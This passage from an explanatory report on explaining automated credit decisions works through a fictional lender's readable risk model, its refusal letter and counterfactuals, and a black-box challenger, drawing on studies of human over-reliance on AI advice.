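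Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing* because they make people think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think*, one of several studies of these measures cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), reports that they can reduce over-reliance. According to *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment by Li and colleagues found that combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. Because the experiment combined the two, the improvements can't be credited to the explanations alone.

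Showing how certain the model is takes less work than explaining its answer. *First Impressions* also reports that a confidence score helped people adjust their trust when they estimated housing values. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities corrected 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a language model's explanation, though the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. On the logic questions, showing probabilities helped no more than showing the answer alone, so probabilities can't always replace reasons.

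Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided the puzzles where it gave its top answer a much higher probability than the next, and people had decided the rest. Accuracy in the group with probabilities would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. But the share of the AI's errors that people corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, because people could not have overruled the AI on the puzzles it decided. In decisions about individuals, such a rule would also remove the meaningful human involvement that some legal duties depend on.

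Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's weights until the user asks for them, but did not test this. The idea resembles the ICO's layered approach and has the same weakness, since the people who most need the detail may not think to ask for it.

### People who receive a decision

None of these experiments gave people an explanation of a decision that an organisation had just made about them. The participants were volunteers, data scientists or clinicians who judged apartments, puzzles or other people's X-rays. An applicant refused a loan, by contrast, has one case and no practice, wants a different result, and knows their own history better than anyone at the bank.

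The last difference could make explanations more useful to applicants than to staff. A loan officer who reads "three missed payments to a phone company" has little way of knowing that the applicant never had a contract with that company, but the applicant knows it immediately. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know which records the lender used and whom to contact, but may not need the model's weights. Someone who wants to argue that a 15-point deduction is too harsh does need the weights.

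Applicants are also easier to mislead, because they usually cannot run the model or compare their case with others. A letter that convinces a wrongly refused applicant that the decision was fair would score well on trust and satisfaction but discourage a justified complaint. The results from the intensive-care doctors are another reason not to rely on asking people whether a letter helped.

A lender could run the missing experiment by randomly sending each rejected applicant either its current refusal letter or a new version, both truthful and legally sufficient. It would then count how many people in each group corrected a record or had the refusal overturned. If 2% succeed with the current letter and 3% with the new one, the lender would need to send about 3,800 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should count successful challenges rather than complaints, because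 a confusing letter can also produce more complaints.

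## What does the whole pipeline look like for one loan decision?

A lender decides on 10,000 small personal loan applications a year and wants a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default. The lender and the applicant are fictional, and all the numbers are illustrative, so the model's weights don't describe real borrowers.

### Grading the decision and choosing the data

The team rates the decision's impact before designing anything, as the ICO's *Task 1* recommends. A refusal can leave someone without a car or with a more expensive loan elsewhere, and the data describe people's behaviour, so the team records the decision as high impact and commits to an interpretable model. It prioritises rationale and responsibility explanations. It adds a data explanation because credit records can contain mistakes, and a fairness explanation because social data can reflect discrimination.

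The team then drops postcode, which is a close proxy for ethnicity in this lender's city. It also drops the branch where the person applied, since most people use the nearest one and the branch therefore indicates where they live. Some proxies are harder to notice. In a recruitment example from the ICO, having attended an all-male school is correlated with later success in well-paid jobs, and a model that learns this may discriminate against applicants who are not men.

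A supplier also offers data on how applicants run down their phone batteries. Banks have used such data. CNNMoney (2016) reported on Lenddo, a Singapore start-up whose founder, Jeff Stewart, believed that battery patterns show how consistent people are and how much they plan ahead. Extremely well-maintained phones also counted against people, because the algorithm "looks poorly upon someone who is too robotic". Lenddo worked mainly in countries where most people had no bank account or credit card, so some of its borrowers might otherwise have had no chance of a loan. This lender's applicants, by contrast, have credit records. When the team tries to write down what battery use represents, the best it can offer is "planning ahead". It rejects the data because an old phone or a long shift away from a charger would produce the same pattern as poor planning.

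Three features remain: missed payments in the past year, the share of the card limit in use, and time in the current job. A credit agency supplies the first two and the applicant supplies the third.

### The model

The team fits an additive model:

log-odds of default = −2.0 + missed payments + limit used + time in job

| Feature | Lowest risk | Middle | Highest risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments in the past year | None: −0.4 | One: +0.5 | More: +1.1 |
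| Credit limit used | Under 30%: −0.5 | 30 to 70%: 0 | Over 70%: +0.8 |
| Time in job | Longer than four years: −0.3 | One to four years: 0 | Under a year: +0.3 |

The lender refuses loans when the risk is above 25%, which corresponds to log-odds of about −1.1. With three features in three bands each, there are only 27 possible kinds of applicant, so the team can work out every decision in advance.

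| | Under 30% of limit used | 30 to 70% | Over 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No missed payments | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| One | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| More | Approve | Approve only after more than four years in the job | Refuse |

Time in the job changes the decision in only one of the nine cells. Older people have often been in their jobs longer, so this feature could be a proxy for age, and the team can see from the grid where to look for the effect. A weakness of the bands is that moving from 70% to 71% of the limit raises the estimated risk from 23% to 40% for someone with one missed payment and a new job. More bands would make this jump smaller but the table longer.

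### The applicant's score

The applicant has missed one payment, uses 82% of the card limit (£4,100 of £5,000) and has been in the job for eight months.

−2.0 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.4

risk = 1 / (1 + e^0.4) ≈ 40%

The lender refuses the loan. To rank the reasons, it has to compare the applicant with others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of the US rules on refusal notices. In *Comment for 1002.9*, it accepts a comparison with either all applicants or those at or slightly above the passing score.

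Across all this lender's applicants, the average terms are 0 for limit used, −0.07 for missed payments and −0.06 for time in the job. Suppose the applicants who only just pass have all been in their jobs for under a year, and six in ten of them have no missed payments but use over 70% of their limit. The others have one missed payment and use 30 to 70%.

| Feature | Applicant's term | Above the average of all applicants | Above the average of those who only just pass |
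| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit used | +0.8 | +0.80 | +0.32 |
| Missed payments | +0.5 | +0.57 | +0.54 |
| Time in job | +0.3 | +0.36 | 0 |

The order of the reasons changes even though the model is easy to read. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, say the second comparison is better justified. A notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so the comparison should be close to the standard for approval. Here both comparisons give the same two main reasons. The lender uses all applicants as the comparison, lists the card limit first because the applicant can do something about it, and records the choice.

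### What would have changed the decision?

The lender finds the counterfactuals by changing one term at a time and adding up again.

| Change | Log-odds | Risk | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.4 | 40% | Refuse |
| 30 to 70% of the limit used | −1.2 | 23% | Approve |
| Under 30% of the limit used | −1.7 | 15% | Approve |
| No missed payment | −1.3 | 21% | Approve |
| One to four years in the job | −0.7 | 33% | Refuse |
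| More than four years in the job | −1.0 | 27% | Refuse |

On this card, 70% of the limit is £3,500, so paying off £600 would have been enough. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, but that row shows that an error in the payment record would make the refusal wrong. Time in the job raised the score, but no length of time would have led to approval by itself.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) calls reasons like this last one "reasons without recourse". It proposes scoring each feature by the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. The applicant's limit used could change from 82% to any of 100 other whole percentages, and 71 of those would lead to approval, so limit used scores 0.71. Time in the job scores 0. The method doesn't account for how hard each change is. Paying off £600, for example, may take months.

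### The notice and its second layer

The lender sends this notice:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer program made this decision.
>
> The main reasons are:
>
> - You were using 82% of your card limit (£4,100 of £5,000).
> - You missed one payment in the past year, according to [name of phone company].
>
> You have also been in your job for less than a year. This counted against you, but more time in the job would not have changed the decision by itself.
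>
> If you had been using £3,500 or less of your card limit, with everything else the same, we would have approved the loan. We cannot promise to approve a later application, because other details may have changed by then.
>
> If any of these facts is wrong, or you would like a person to review the decision, you can contact [name and telephone number].

To decide what else to include, the lender can use an experiment by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as five credit applicants and to accept or challenge each decision, three of which were wrong. The table shows how many people challenged the wrong decisions, by the explanation they saw.

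| What was wrong | All the data available to the algorithm | Only the features used, with their importance | Features used, with importance, sources and averages | The same, plus the exact rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Too much reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| A relevant feature ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

People who saw all the data, including data the algorithm had not used, were best at noticing that the algorithm had ignored something important, such as a high income. Adding the exact rule made people worse at spotting faulty logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may have checked whether the algorithm followed the rule instead of asking whether the rule was sound. Yet people who saw how the features counted toward the decision felt more confident about challenging decisions than those who saw only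 the data.

The applicants were imaginary, and "wrong" meant that the decision disagreed with the researchers' own simplified predictions. Even so, the lender has reason to list the data it did not use and to leave the rule for the second layer, which reads:

> We based your score on your card use and missed payment, as reported by [name of credit agency], and on how long you told us you had been in your job. We also have your income, age and address, but did not use them. Everyone starts at −2.0. Your card use added 0.8, your missed payment 0.5 and your time in the job 0.3, which gives −0.4. From this we estimate a 40% risk that you would not repay, and we refuse loans above 25%. You can see the full points table here. Without the missed payment, your risk would have been 21% and we would have approved the loan. With more than four years in your job, it would have been 27% and we would still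 have refused it. In tests on past loans, the score was wrong about 15 people in 100. You can read here how we test whether it treats groups of people fairly. The head of consumer lending is responsible for the model, and the review team can overturn its decisions.

The applicant calls the next day. The card company raised the limit to £6,000 last month, but the credit agency still has the old figure. The true share is 68% and the risk is 23%, so the reviewer approves the loan.

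The applicant also mentions moving to this job straight from nine years at another firm. The ICO wants reviewers to ask whether a statistical pattern fits the person's circumstances, and the penalty for a new job hardly fits this applicant's. Removing that penalty would have lowered the original risk only to 33%, so the incorrect card limit mattered more.

### A more accurate challenger

The lender has also trained a black-box challenger model on the same past loans. The challenger is wrong in about 14% of cases and the readable model in about 15%, so the challenger makes about 100 fewer errors in 10,000 decisions.

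The lender first checks whether the difference between the two models could be due to chance. The challenger made 20 fewer errors on 2,000 test cases. If exactly one of the two models is right in 150 of those cases, the 95% range runs from 4 more errors to 44 fewer. Over 10,000 decisions, the challenger might make anywhere from 20 more errors to 220 fewer.

The next question is who would gain. Of the 100 errors, 60 are loans to people who would not repay them, and an estimated 40 are refusals of people who would have repaid.

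In exchange, the explanations would become less reliable. The lender refuses about 2,400 people a year. If a post-hoc method gave 5% of them the wrong main reason, 120 people would receive a misleading letter. The accuracy test also leaves out some benefits of the readable model, because it treats the recorded data as correct. Suppose 48 refused applicants a year, like the one with the outdated card limit, find a mistake that reverses their refusal. If only half of them found it with the challenger's vaguer reasons, 24 wrongful refusals would stand, and the challenger's advantage would shrink from 100 errors to 76.

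The lender keeps the readable model and records why:

| Entry | The lender's record |
| --- | --- |
| Measured advantage | 100 fewer errors in 10,000 decisions; range from 20 more to 220 fewer |
| Who would gain | 60 fewer unpaid loans; an estimated 40 fewer wrongful refusals |
| Who would lose | About 120 people given the wrong main reason; about 24 data errors left uncorrected |
| Attempts to close the gap | Three more readable features tested; none helped reliably |
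| Use of the challenger | Comparison only; loan officers do not see its scores |
| Next review | In 12 months, or sooner if the error rate rises |

The entry on loan officers matters because the ICO wants lenders to document a challenger model whenever it processes applicants' data, even for comparison. If staff see the challenger's results while they decide, the lender must explain it to the same standard as the main model.

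Another lender could reasonably choose the challenger, particularly if a larger test confirmed the advantage and most of the errors it avoided were wrongful refusals. That lender would then have to show that the challenger's explanations were more reliable than this lender assumed.

### If one stage fails

Suppose the lender had accepted the phone-battery data, and an irregular pattern added the 0.8 that card use adds now. The sum would still be −0.4, and the letter could truthfully give "phone battery use" as the main reason. The CFPB interpretation requires a lender to state the actual reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. But even a better letter could not give the applicant a target like the £600 one or a way to check the figure. Charging more regularly might not help if the score also penalised phones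 that were too well kept, and few people keep a record of their battery level, whereas card statements show what they owe.

If the data are sound but a black box makes the decision, the lender can still rerun the model with £3,500 of card debt and report truthfully whether the applicant would have passed. The list of reasons is less dependable. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Correcting the card use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the card figure were wrong, as it was for this applicant, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it.

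The comparison group can also change the main reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates an applicant with a recent serious late payment who used 53% of the available credit. The late payment was the main reason when the applicant was compared with a broad group of people who had only just passed, but credit use came first when the group's payment histories were closer to the applicant's. The readable model has the same problem, but its second layer shows all three terms, so no reason is hidden. With a black box, the applicant sees only the reasons the lender's method selected. For one person refused by a boosted-tree model, Cheon and colleagues found that none of the four features with the highest SHAP scores could have led to approval if changed alone, but two other features could.

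Finally, suppose everything works except the notice, which gives the reason as "credit history". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on checklist reasons that fail to identify the real ones accurately and specifically. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* reported that "purchasing history" would be too general a reason when a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of their spending. The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, but lenders must still give specific reasons.

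A notice can also be accurate but of little use. The CFPB interpretation doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against someone, so a lender can just write "length of residence". This applicant might read only "credit limit used, missed payments, time in job". Without the £5,000 figure, the applicant would not notice the outdated limit, and without the counterfactuals, they might decide to wait until they had been in the job for a full year. Four months later, if the agency still had the old limit and the missed payment still counted, the risk would be 33% and the lender would refuse the loan again.
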